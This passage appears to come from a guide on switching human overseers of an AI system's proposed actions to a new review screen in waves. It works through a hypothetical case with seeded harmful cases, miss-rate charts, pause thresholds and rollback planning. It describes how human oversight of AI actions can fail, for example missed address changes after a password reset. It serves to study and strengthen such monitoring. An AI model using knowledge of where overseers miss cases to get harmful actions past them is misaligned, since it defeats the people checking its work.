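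Suppose the baseline miss rate is 10% and the first wave gets these results after go-live. The last column estimates misses and needless blocks together on real proposals.

| | Misses in 150 seeded cases | Chart total | Needless blocks | Wrong decisions per 1,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, weekly average | 15 | – | 5% | 51 |
| Week 5 | 24 | 2 | 6% | 62 |
| Week 6 | 27 | 7 | 4.5% | 48 |
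| Week 7 | 29 | 14 | 3.5% | 38 |

By week 7, total errors are a quarter below the baseline, but overseers are missing almost twice as many harmful cases. The chart has passed 10, so the safety lead pauses. She keeps the wave at 750 proposals and sends its address changes and account closures to the two waiting waves. A manager who tracked only total errors would have moved the wave to full load early.

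The waiting waves still miss about 10% of their seeded cases, so the cases have not become harder. Of the first wave's 80 misses since go-live, 52 were address changes shortly after a password reset, although these made up only a quarter of the harmful seeded cases. The new screen shows the reset on a second tab. The firm moves this information to the first tab, sets the chart back to zero and repeats the four weeks at reduced load. This time the wave misses 29 of 300 in the last two weeks and passes.

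The wave handles about 450 real harmful proposals a week at reduced load. If overseers missed these as often as the seeded ones, about 105 more harmful actions got through in the three weeks than at the baseline rate. If the alarm limit had been 5 instead of 10, the safety lead would have paused a week earlier and might have prevented about 40 of them. If all 90 overseers had switched on the same day, about 315 more harmful actions would have got through than at the baseline rate.

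Nearly all the numbers in these gates are choices. No experiment shows that 15% is a tolerable miss rate after go-live, that four weeks at reduced load are enough or that a chart should sound an alarm at 10. The 5% significance level and 80% power in the sample-size formula are also conventions. The firm can, however, calculate how often a threshold will lead to the wrong decision. If the correlation is 0.05, a wave whose true miss rate is 20% has about a 4% chance of passing the limit of 45 misses. With the limit of 36 at full load, a wave whose true miss rate has returned to 10% will still fail about one time in seven, and one whose rate is still 15% will pass about one time in eight. A firm that handles only small refunds could reasonably accept looser limits.

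### Why going back can cause errors

Returning to the old procedure is also a change of procedure. By the end of week 8, an overseer in the first wave has handled about 3,000 proposals on the new screen. If that screen swapped the positions of "approve" and "reject", going back swaps them again. If it opened the customer's history automatically, she may no longer think to open it herself. The tablet experiment found slower responses after such a return, but no increase in errors. However, it did not involve decisions like hers.

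This is why the table sets the limit for a return at 30% (45 of 150) rather than 15%. Suppose going back would temporarily raise the old procedure's miss rate from 10% to 20%. With 450 real harmful proposals a week, the wave would then miss 90. Under the new procedure, it misses 135 at a 30% miss rate and about 68 at 15%, so going back reduces misses only in the first case. At 15%, the firm does better to keep the new procedure and fix it, unless it has no idea what is wrong.

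ICO suggests having a fall-back option in case reviewers find a problem that calls the AI system's competence into question, and agreeing how long to use it while developers fix the problem. Returning to the old oversight procedure needs the same preparation. The firm has to keep the old software running, decide which procedure applies to proposals already in the queue, and have people who still know the old steps. While the second and third waves are waiting to switch, their 60 overseers use the old procedure every day and can take over the most serious cases, so the first wave may not have to go back to it. Nobody practises the old procedure once the third wave has switched.

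If a wave returns, the firm should treat that day as another go-live, with fewer proposals per overseer and a few practice cases in which the newer habit gives the wrong answer. The firm should keep running seeded cases without a break, because the assumed rise to 20% is a guess and it will want to know quickly if that guess was too low.
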